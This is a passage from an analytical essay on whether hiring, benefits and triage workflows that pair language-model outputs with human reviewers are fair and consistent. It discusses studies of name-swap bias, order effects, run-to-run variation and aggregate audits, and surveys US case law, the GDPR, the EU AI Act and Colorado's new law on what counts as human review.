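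These results assume that the person is rational and has wrong beliefs but no wish to discriminate, and that the records are unbiased. A recruiter who dislikes group B would not decide differently after learning that its members perform well. If past managers underrated B's members, separate averages would reproduce that bias.

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 estimates of people's scores on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, together with the average score of similar people, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some participants saw averages that pooled men and women, while others saw separate averages for each. Women had scored higher on average. Participants who saw pooled averages estimated that men had done better, while the estimates of those who saw separate averages showed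 no detectable difference between men and women.

That fits the theory, but a closer comparison fits it less neatly. When the researchers compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants given pooled averages rated them about equally, while those given separate averages rated women higher. Separate averages made the estimates more accurate but increased the disparity between otherwise similar people, which is what the formal model measures. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores for each gender, rather than held a low opinion of women. Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the results are best read as evidence that a group-blind prediction does not guarantee equal treatment. Gaudeul's experiment also supports this, since professionals who used a model without nationality still favoured German applicants.

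Fairness at one stage may even conflict in principle with fairness at another. Gillis and colleagues report that Morgan and Pass (2019) studied a machine that classifies people and a person who uses the classification to make a decision. For the kinds of discrimination they considered, only trivial cases avoided it in both the classification and the decision. If that holds widely, most workflows cannot be fair at every stage, and fairness in the final decision should take priority.

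In the theory, a group-aware prediction helps because it is accurate about each group. A model that wrongly underrates B would reinforce the decision-maker's mistake. The argument also covers only people whose cases reach a decision-maker. The firm acts directly on the model's output for the 900 applicants whom the recruiter never reads about, so the results for automatic use apply to them.

### Judging every stage

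In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a narrow majority of the U.S. Supreme Court took the opposing position, that a fair result does not excuse an unfair step. Connecticut required candidates for permanent welfare supervisor posts to pass a written test before it considered them further. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54 per cent passed, compared with about 80 per cent of the 259 white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. Four Black employees who had done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and sued.

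More than a year later, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted candidates from among those who had passed. According to Justice Brennan's opinion for the Court, it considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority, and then applied what an appeals court called an affirmative-action programme. The Cato Institute reports that the state promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white candidates, or 22.9 per cent of Black applicants and 13.5 per cent of white applicants. By the multiplication used above, Black candidates who passed were promoted at about 2.5 times the rate of white candidates who passed. The result resembles the recruiter's 5–5 hiring on a larger scale, and it did not help the four candidates who sued.

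The U.S. Supreme Court held that a balanced "bottom line" neither stops employees from bringing a claim nor gives the employer a defence. The majority reasoned that Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work, protects each employee's opportunity to compete, and that an employer cannot make up for denying it by favouring other members of the same group. The employer could still win by showing that the test was related to the job, so the ruling doesn't require equal pass rates at every stage, but an employer must be able to justify a stage where they differ. The firm could not justify its shortlist this way because its applicants are equally qualified.

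Four justices dissented. They argued that adverse impact is a claim about groups, so a group that did well overall had not suffered it. Most federal courts that had considered the bottom-line defence before 1982 had accepted it. Yellen (1982) proposed a modified version of the defence as a compromise in *Bottom Line Defense in Title VII Actions*, and Lasker (1990) was still criticising the decision eight years later in *Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense*.

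The dissent also pointed out that an employer could avoid the ruling by dropping the pass mark and treating the test as one factor in an overall judgement. A language model's score can work like that if the recruiter reads every application and weighs the score with everything else. But if the score is used to produce a shortlist, it works as a pass mark.

*Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) dealt with a biased recommendation. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. The hospital's vice-president of human resources looked through his personnel file and dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled that the hospital could be liable even though the vice-president was unbiased.

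Under the ruling, an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to military service, commits an act intended to cause a dismissal or similar penalty, and that act is a sufficiently direct cause of the penalty. A separate investigation by the decision-maker does not automatically break the causal link, but it does if it leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act.

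A language model has no hostility and no intent in the legal sense, so half of this test cannot apply to it. *Staub* would fit better if a manager deliberately instructed the model to mark down reservists, because the manager would have the motive and would be using the model to act on it. If the bias comes from training text, *Teal* is the closer precedent, since an adverse-impact claim does not depend on motive.

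The reasoning about causes carries over more easily. The vice-president reviewed the file, but it contained the biased accusation. A recruiter who checks a model's recommendation against the same model's summary is in much the same position.

### When fair steps make an unfair workflow

A workflow can fail an approximate fairness standard even if every stage meets it. For example, if a model's shortlist and the recruiter's choice each have an impact ratio of 0.85, both stages pass the four-fifths rule. But the ratios multiply, so the workflow has a ratio of 0.72 and fails.

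Dwork and Ilvento prove that stricter standards can fail in combination too. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances:

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p_u and p_v are the chances that two people, u and v, are selected, and D(u, v) measures how much u and v differ in ways relevant to the task. If they differ only in name, D is 0 and their chances must be equal.

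Two selection processes that are each fair on their own can produce an unfair result when they compete for the same people. Suppose a recruitment agency's software puts each applicant forward for one job at most, and a sales job takes priority over an engineering job. Two equally good engineers each have a 50 per cent chance of selection for the engineering job if the software considers them for it. One also has a 60 per cent chance of selection for sales, and the other a 10 per cent chance. The better salesperson therefore has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent chance of getting the engineering job, while the other has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent chance. Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one of the jobs at random for each person before running the selection for it, although this fills fewer places.

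Their online advertising example shows how a repair can miss the people who need it. A shop that sells household goods outbids a recruiter to advertise to new mothers, so fewer women than men see the recruiter's job advertisement. The recruiter responds by bidding more for women in general. Equal shares of men and women now see the advertisement, but most of the additional women are not mothers, and mothers still don't see it. A check by gender would not reveal the problem. The recruiter in the running example makes the same kind of repair by hiring 5 people from each group.

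Equal selection rates at each stage can also produce unequal rates overall when chances of passing vary more within one group than the other. To adapt one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, suppose every member of B has a 75 per cent chance of passing a stage, while half of A's members are certain to pass and the other half have a 50 per cent chance. Both groups pass at 75 per cent. If everyone must pass two such stages, with the same chances each time, 62.5 per cent of A gets through but only 56.25 per cent of B. An auditor who tested each stage on all applicants would see no gap. Among people who passed the first stage, the second-stage pass rates would be 83 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B, so an audit of the recruiter should use the people who reach the recruiter.

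Requiring a set number of selections from each group can conflict with treating similar people alike. If 10 members of group A and 50 equally able members of group B apply for 20 places, and half the places must go to A, then every applicant from A gets a place but only one in five from B does. Selecting equal numbers from each group gives equal selection rates only when equal numbers apply.

The order in which a recruiter reads candidates also affects fairness. A recruiter who works down a list and stops after finding ten good people may judge each of them fairly and still give the people at the bottom no chance. Dwork and Ilvento show that putting everyone in random order before applying a fair selection keeps the whole process individually fair. This is another reason to show the recruiter the shortlist in random order.

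They also prove that a designer can sometimes combine steps that look unfair into a fair system. Testing the parts alone therefore can't establish whether a workflow is fair, so the whole workflow needs its own test, whichever position one takes on *Teal*.

### Audits that average over jobs

An average over many jobs can hide unfairness, just as a balanced final result can. Bommasani and colleagues found this in the records of pymetrics, the company whose models scored applicants' performance in online games. Across all jobs combined, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had reported. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately.

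| Group | Selection rate over all positions | Impact ratio over all positions | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance, so the figures in the last column are statistically corrected for this. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent. The affected positions were also popular, and received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

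Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains in an interview with Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that a model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for each kind of job. A tool recommends 50 members of A for each kind, but 70 members of B for warehouse jobs and 30 for finance jobs. Each group receives 100 recommendations in total, so the ratio of B's recommendations to A's is 1 overall, but it is 0.6 in finance. The extra warehouse recommendations don't help members of B who applied only for finance jobs.

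The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model while building it, but neither precaution was enough. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately. They warn that New York City's official guidance on its hiring-audit law appears to let a supplier merge data from many employers.

Only about 40 per cent of applicants in the study stated their race. The researchers had no independent measure of who was qualified, so they could not compare true-positive rates. They also did not see the employers' final choices, which might have been more balanced than the recommendations. But since employers typically rejected people the software did not recommend, any balancing would mostly have helped other members of their group. Models that read CVs could do better or worse than models that score games, but averaging their results over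 many jobs could also hide differences between groups.

### How much allowance a reviewer earns the model

Premise 4 fails for shortlists and other kinds of triage. The model's output is final for anyone it removes, so the shortlist must meet whatever standard the firm would apply to a fully automated decision, even if the later choice among those who remain is fair.

The premise is more plausible where a reviewer reads every case and the model only advises, since the advice then counts only for the weight *f* that the reviewer gives it. Suppose the recruiter would otherwise choose equally from two groups of the same size. To keep the impact ratio at 0.8 or above, group A's share of the jobs can be at most 55.6 per cent, so its share of the model's recommendations can be at most

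50 + 5.6/*f* per cent

If the recruiter gives the model's advice a weight of 0.9, close to the weight Wilson and colleagues' participants gave severely biased advice, the limit is about 56 per cent, almost the same as for a model that decides alone. With a weight of 0.2, the limit is 78 per cent. The model can therefore be much less fair only if the recruiter largely ignores it, in which case the firm gains little from using it.

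Firms have less reason to relax counterfactual fairness at the model's stage than any other standard. They can test it easily, and a candidate's name is rarely a good reason to change a summary. The best argument for an exception is Gillis and colleagues' theory that information about groups can correct a reviewer's false beliefs. To rely on this theory, a firm would need evidence that its own recruiters hold such beliefs and change them when shown the data, as well as legal advice on whether it may use group membership at all.

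## Which consistency standards still apply

Submitting the same CV under two names tests for only one kind of inconsistency. Under Premise 4, only the final outcome needs to be fair and consistent, so a model could give erratic advice as long as the final decisions were consistent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of consistency in question.

### Kinds of consistency

Four kinds of consistency matter, and all can be measured. Repeatability means that a model gives the same answer when it sees the same case twice, and invariance means that an irrelevant change to the case does not alter the answer. Agreement between reviewers means that two recruiters with the same CV and the same advice make the same decision. Version stability means that a supplier's new model treats a case as the old one did. The principle that like cases should be treated alike is a moral demand, and applying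 it requires judging which cases are alike.

If a model accepts a particular case with probability *p*, two identical applicants get different answers with probability

2·*p*·(1 − *p*)

The chance that two identical applicants get different answers is zero if the model always gives the same answer and reaches 50 per cent if it accepts the case half the time. If the model accepts the case in 90 per cent of runs, the chance is 18 per cent.

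The moral principle does not always require repeatability. The firm in the running example must turn away 990 applicants who are as good as the 10 it hires. A lottery would be a fair way to choose, although it would give identical applicants different results. A model that always chose the same 10 people because of how they laid out their CVs would be repeatable but less fair than the lottery.

Consistency standards still apply to benefits and court cases, because two people in identical circumstances have the same entitlement. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes James Shull, an American judge who settled a child custody case by tossing a coin, and quotes a legal scholar who ranks this "among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct". The study asked leading models of the time 500 difficult legal questions, 20 times each. It set the temperature, which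 controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, so the models should always have picked the most likely word. They still sometimes found for different parties when asked the same question again.

### Repeatable but biased

An organisation can get repeatable answers more easily when it runs a model on its own computers. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used 352 records of children who came to an emergency department to test ten models that hospitals can run themselves. The models rated each child on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. With random word choice switched off, seven of the ten models gave the same answer for each case in all five runs.

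The researchers then added a single phrase to each record, such as one about the patient's language, housing or insurance, without changing the medical details. They instructed the models to ignore such information. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the seven perfectly repeatable models, still changed its ratings. When the phrase mentioned the need for an interpreter, the model rated 17.1 per cent of the children as more urgent than before and 8.8 per cent as less urgent. When the phrase gave the language as English, it rated 4.8 per cent as more urgent and 14.2 per cent as less urgent. Mentioning unstable housing also tended to raise the urgency rating, while mentioning stable housing tended to lower it.

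This favours children whose families may struggle to explain what is wrong, which a hospital might defend as a sensible precaution, but it also moves other children down the queue. A nurse who reran the same record would get the same answer and so would not detect the bias. After extra training on triage cases, 5.3 per cent of added phrases changed this model's answer, down from 16.0 per cent. The retrained model still reacted to medical facts, and gave a more urgent rating in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure.

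GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was also perfectly repeatable, changed its answer after 53 per cent of the phrases about race or language. That figure overstates any bias between groups because the comparison was with a record without such a phrase, so changes after "White" or "English" also counted. Part of the effect may be a reaction to any extra text.

A common remedy for poor repeatability can make bias worse. A firm can run its model five times on each CV and take the majority answer. For a CV that the model accepts in 90 per cent of runs, this cuts the chance that two identical applicants get different answers from 18 per cent to less than 2 per cent. But suppose the model accepts a borderline CV 60 per cent of the time under one name and 40 per cent under another. Majority voting changes these rates to 68 and 32 per cent, which nearly doubles the gap.

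Repeated agreement is not evidence of accuracy either. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge what kind of evidence each of 86 research papers provided. Each model sorted the papers twice, with slightly different information each time. All four runs agreed on 53 papers, but 17 of those labels (32 per cent) were wrong when checked against the full texts. The models had seen only titles, some of the abstracts and, in half the runs, a few notes. Running them again could not supply the missing information. Similarly, a recruiter who resubmits a CV and gets the same answer may take it for confirmation, when the model has only judged the same incomplete evidence again.

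A model can also be consistent because it is insensitive to things that matter. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, wrote CVs for 14 jobs in India and removed or added qualifications. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered the average score it received from the model MiniMax-M3 from 72.0 to 59.5. But when asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the model answered yes every time, with or without the qualifications.

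### Fair on average but arbitrary to individuals

A model can also treat two groups almost equally and still be unpredictable for individuals. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, took 9,346 descriptions of adult emergency patients and made a second version of each with the other gender and a different first name. At temperature 0, five models rated both versions on the Emergency Severity Index. The researchers repeated the test after removing the name, age and gender from both versions.

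| Model | Pairs with different ratings, gender and name swapped | Pairs with different ratings, details removed | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was (swapped pairs) | Gap between women and men in the two most urgent levels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.4 |
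| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.4 |

Nemotron placed almost equal shares of women and men in the two most urgent levels, so it would pass a test that compares group rates. But it rated the two versions of the same patient differently in 43.8 per cent of pairs.

Young and Matthews attribute such changes to the swap of gender and name. They had run Gemini twice on about 500 identical descriptions, and only 0.4 per cent of its ratings changed, but they did not repeat this check on the other models. With name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a patient should be identical, yet Nemotron still rated 63.5 per cent of the pairs differently. Most of its inconsistency is therefore probably random variation between runs rather than a response to gender.

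Random variation can also hide a real bias. DeepSeek gave different ratings about as often with the details removed as with gender swapped, which again suggests a lot of randomness. Randomness alone should harm women and men equally often, but DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. When the researchers removed the details, the imbalance disappeared.

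Roy and colleagues found a similar contrast between average and individual results in hiring. Across their four models, surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes had no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting. But one model gave the same CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and some showed a gap in the opposite direction, so they are not evidence of bias against a group. Such a gap would still matter to an applicant if it put their score below the cut-off.

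### The order of candidates

An applicant's place in a list is irrelevant to merit, but it often affects a model's choice. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between pairs of people. The models chose the person listed first 57.2 per cent of the time when deciding who should receive a benefit, such as a promotion or a loan. The order had little or no effect when they were deciding who should receive a penalty, such as a layoff.

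Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five newer models rank groups of four applicants for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But being listed first improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places, about twice the largest racial effect measured in the rankings. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

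In the hiring tests by Roy and colleagues, by contrast, all four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer therefore can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment, because even the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task.

Order effects can also create differences between groups. If the firm lists applicants alphabetically, position depends on surname, and surnames differ between ethnic groups. If it lists them by date of application, people with less free time may tend to come last. Shuffling the list removes the link between position and group but leaves each applicant's result partly to luck. Having the model score each CV separately avoids order effects. Roy and colleagues found that scores out of 100 also reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no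 answers did.

### Repeated runs and new versions

Random variation tends to cancel out in totals, so an organisation that monitors only totals may miss it. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a model compared two other models' answers to 50 prompts, repeating the exercise ten times at temperature 0. On average, 6.4 per cent of the verdicts changed between runs, but the overall winner was the same every time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a higher rate, 21.2 per cent, for two closely matched models, yet the overall ranking barely moved. Neither study involved decisions about people, but a firm that counted how many applicants its model shortlisted each month could see a steady total while which applicants were shortlisted depended on chance.

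In a stability check on a grading model, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that verdicts changed only where the model's probability of a "yes" was close to 50 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring for a hospital with a few borderline patients, but much less so for the firm, because all its applicants are equally qualified and many may be close to the cut-off.

A model's randomness is not a proper lottery, in which everyone has the same chance, because a model may give one applicant a 90 per cent chance and an equally good applicant 50 per cent.

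A change of model can move the cut-off. Roy and colleagues found the score that best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A firm that replaced one with the other and kept a cut-off of 60 would change its hiring standard without deciding to. The firm might not know the model had changed, because customers can ask a supplier for the "latest" version and receive whichever one is current. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the "latest" version and did not record which version answered in its main runs.

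New versions of a model are often better, and it would be unreasonable to keep a worse one just for consistency. Employers and courts also revise their standards. But job applicants in the same round compete with one another, so an employer should not change the model halfway through. A benefits office has less freedom, since a claimant in April can reasonably ask why someone in the same circumstances got a different answer in March under the same rules.

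### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer can make decisions more consistent or less. The earlier formula for how a reviewer passes on bias works here too, with *f* as the share of the time the reviewer follows the model and *h* as the chance that the reviewer would otherwise accept the case. The chance of acceptance becomes

*q* = *f*·*p* + (1 − *f*)·*h*

and two identical applicants get different answers with probability 2·*q*·(1 − *q*).

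When the model accepts a case in 90 per cent of runs, two identical applicants get different answers 18 per cent of the time. If a reviewer follows the model 80 per cent of the time and otherwise always accepts the case, the acceptance rate rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 92 per cent, and the chance of different answers falls to about 15 per cent. If the reviewer instead accepts the case only 70 per cent of the time when not following the model, the acceptance rate falls to 86 per cent and the chance of different answers rises to about 24 per cent.

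That makes the workflow less consistent than the model alone but more consistent than the same reviewer working without the model, who would give identical applicants different answers 42 per cent of the time. The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation would otherwise do.

Inconsistency is worse when applicants have different reviewers. Suppose both reviewers follow the model 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise one always accepts the case and the other always rejects it. The first then accepts it 92 per cent of the time and the second 72 per cent, so two identical applicants with different reviewers get different decisions about 32 per cent of the time.

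If the model's answer determines who is shortlisted, a recruiter who reads only the shortlist can't correct the inconsistency. When two identical applicants each have a 90 per cent chance of being shortlisted, only one of them is shortlisted in 18 per cent of such pairs.

Even reviewers who read every case will rarely notice inconsistent outputs, because they see one output per case and two applicants with identical CVs almost never turn up together.

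The bias in a single output can also be too small to notice. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received a higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Part of the gap came from descriptive words the researchers had added, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. On a single CV, either version could receive the higher estimate, and no recruiter who saw an estimate of $61,000 for a woman would question it on the grounds that it might have been $62,000 for a man.

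### Human decisions are inconsistent too

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people are also inconsistent, and that a model should be compared with real reviewers, not a perfect one. For example, in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave 18 physicians and 17 psychologists in Poland ten fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD, and asked whether each person needed constant or long-term help from someone else. A finding that they do can bring a family substantial support. On average, physicians answered yes in 3.67 of the ten cases and psychologists in 5.35.

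The two professions had rated the people's level of functioning about equally, so they disagreed mainly about what the rule meant by "basic life needs". Most physicians took this to mean things like eating, washing and dressing, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The sample was small, but if the pattern holds, a claimant's support may depend on the assessor's profession. Repeating the assessment with another physician would not reveal this.

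Whether people or models are more consistent depends on the task. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a model that listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how closely two lists matched, with 100 per cent meaning they were identical. Two runs of the model scored 78.3 per cent against each other, while two human experts scored 88.1. For the legal sources cited, the model scored 73.2 per cent and the experts 97.1, although a filter for invented citations would have removed some of the model's variation.

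By contrast, when Shi and colleagues sorted research papers, the models agreed with themselves more often than two of the human coders agreed with each other. The two coders agreed on 13 of 16 papers (81 per cent). Claude Opus 5 agreed with itself on 78 of 86 (91 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 75 (87 per cent), even though the information they received differed between runs. As the wrong labels showed, this did not make the models more reliable about what the papers contained.

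If reviewers all follow the same advice, their decisions should become more alike. In the example of the two reviewers who disagree completely, the gap between their acceptance rates narrows from 100 percentage points to 20 when both follow the model 80 per cent of the time. There is little direct evidence, but Roy and colleagues cite research by Fügener and colleagues (2021), who found that working with AI can make individuals more accurate but their judgements less diverse.

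Advice can also create differences between reviewers if some follow it more often than others. Suppose two reviewers would each accept half of a certain kind of case without advice, and the model always recommends acceptance. A reviewer who follows it 80 per cent of the time will accept 90 per cent of these cases, while one who follows it 20 per cent of the time will accept 60 per cent. The Kentucky bail reform had this problem because judges who saw more Black defendants followed lenient recommendations less often.

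Greater agreement is also not always an improvement. Wodziński and colleagues gave their cases to seven language models, and most of the models' answers reflected an interpretation of "basic life needs" similar to the physicians'. The models also found a need for help about as rarely as the physicians did, although the averages may not be directly comparable because each model judged 20 cases and each expert ten. If Polish assessment boards gave such a model to all their assessors, decisions might become more uniform because psychologists adopted the physicians' interpretation. The boards would then have adopted one answer to a disputed question about who deserves support without anyone deliberately choosing it.

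### Which standards can be relaxed

Consistent wording is the clearest standard to relax when a person reads the whole case and makes the decision. Two summaries of the same CV can then differ in phrasing and order as long as both contain the facts that matter. Small differences in a score are also acceptable if the reviewer treats it as a rough guide. The score would need to be much more stable if an automated process compared it with a cut-off.

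The model's advice can also be somewhat less repeatable when the reviewer knows enough to judge the case independently. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient can disregard an odd rating. As with fairness, though, this allowance should be small if reviewers mostly follow the model. Telling the reviewer that a case is borderline, or that two runs disagreed, would probably be more useful than showing one confident answer.

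Invariance to group and order can't be relaxed at any stage that filters people out, because no human later reviews the people the model removes. Such a stage must also be repeatable if the decision concerns an entitlement, such as a benefit. When jobs or grants are limited, chance is an acceptable way to choose among equally good candidates, but the organisation should hold a deliberate draw with equal odds rather than rely on the model's random variation.

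Human review also requires agreement between reviewers, which is not an issue with a single automated model. An organisation that relies on people to correct its model needs them to interpret the rules the same way and to follow or reject the model's advice for similar reasons. The firm avoids this problem only because it has one recruiter. If it hired a second and split the shortlist between them, an applicant's chances could depend on which recruiter opened the file.

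## What the law counts as human review

A firm with one recruiter avoids disagreements between recruiters, but that recruiter may simply approve whoever the model ranks highest. Premise 5 (the review really takes place) then fails, even though a person made every final choice. Some laws apply only when no person was genuinely involved in a decision, so they don't cover a system whose output a person really reviews. Others apply whether or not a person decides, and may require the employer to provide human review.

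### Europe: decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

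Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, routinely applying a model's output without influencing the result does not count as human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities thus rejected a literal reading of "solely" automated, under which a single click by a recruiter would be enough human involvement.

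In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described the method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA, and the bank would be unable to explain the score.

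The court did not say how strongly users must draw on a score for it to count as an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. By that measure, the professionals in Gaudeul's study, who often ignored the grades, did not draw strongly on them, while Wilson's participants, who mostly followed the advice, probably did. The same software could therefore produce automated decisions at one employer and only advice at another, and its supplier might not know which it was producing.

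*Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, reports that most employers the regulator examined regarded their recruitment tools as decision support because they believed people were meaningfully involved. The evidence indicated that these employers were actually using the tools to make solely automated decisions. To meet the regulator's test, a person must be able to really influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who just applies the system's result fails the test, whatever their job title.

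Article 22 gives people a way to obtain human attention, but that attention may not correct an error. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper on human involvement in algorithmic decisions, notes that a person's decision-making is not always better or more transparent than an algorithm's.

In the running example, Article 22 appears to cover the model's removal of 900 applicants, but probably not the recruiter's choice among the 100 shortlisted if the recruiter really considers them. The firm could argue that it needs automatic screening before it can offer anyone a contract, and the 2018 guidelines allow this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. With 1,000 applications the argument is weaker, and even if it succeeded, any of the 900 could still demand that a person look at their case.

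### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, even when a person makes the final choice. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task and do not materially influence the decision. A tool that only converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things like their performance at work, so a tool that ranks applicants by suitability would not qualify.

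Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since professionals in Gaudeul's study followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one despite a written warning. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

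Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but not review of each case. The Act does require two people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for some uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. An employer could arguably meet the oversight requirement with a recruiter who monitors the system and can step in, even if nobody reads most of the rejected applications.

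The duty to inform people is broader. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that it applies whether a system makes decisions about individuals or assists in making them. The firm would have to tell all 1,000 applicants about the model, including those the recruiter interviewed.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not depend on that timetable.

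### Colorado: when an output "materially influences" a decision

Colorado's law covers tools that assist a human decision as well as those that replace one. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, and it replaces a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination that never took effect.

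Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to things such as jobs, housing, loans or public benefits. To meet that test, the output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone decides. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

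A model that produces a shortlist by removing 900 of 1,000 applicants has "constrained" the recruiter's options, even if the recruiter then chooses freely among the other 100.

The law exempts a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". A separate provision excludes a tool used to summarise or organise information only if it produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, calls the exemption for summarising and routing tools helpful.

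Exempting tools that "solely" summarise applications is convenient for employers, but summaries can shift a reviewer's judgement by omitting facts, as Rickman's study of care records suggests. A tool that lists an applicant's past jobs meets that condition, but one that adds "limited leadership potential" does not, because it also draws an inference. The exemption for routing applications for human review does not cover a tool that sends them to a folder nobody opens.

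The law would not cover some of the cases discussed earlier. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a Colorado agency using a model like the DWP's might have no duties under it. It also exempts many healthcare organisations, except when they make employment decisions.

### The presumption and its critics

An employer who claims that a score did not matter has the best access to evidence on the point, because it knows what the recruiter read. Colorado's rule-makers responded with a presumption, which makes the employer disprove influence. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, would have presumed material influence if three conditions held:

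1. The output concerned the individual.
2. The decision-maker reviewed the output, or the tool used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
3. The output was consistent with the final decision.

The department proposed two definitions of a minor factor. Under the first, a factor was minor only if its effect was trifling, while under the second, it could be minor if independent information played a significantly larger role. A score that carries a fifth of the weight is hardly trifling, but it could count as minor under the second definition and still decide between two nearly equal candidates.

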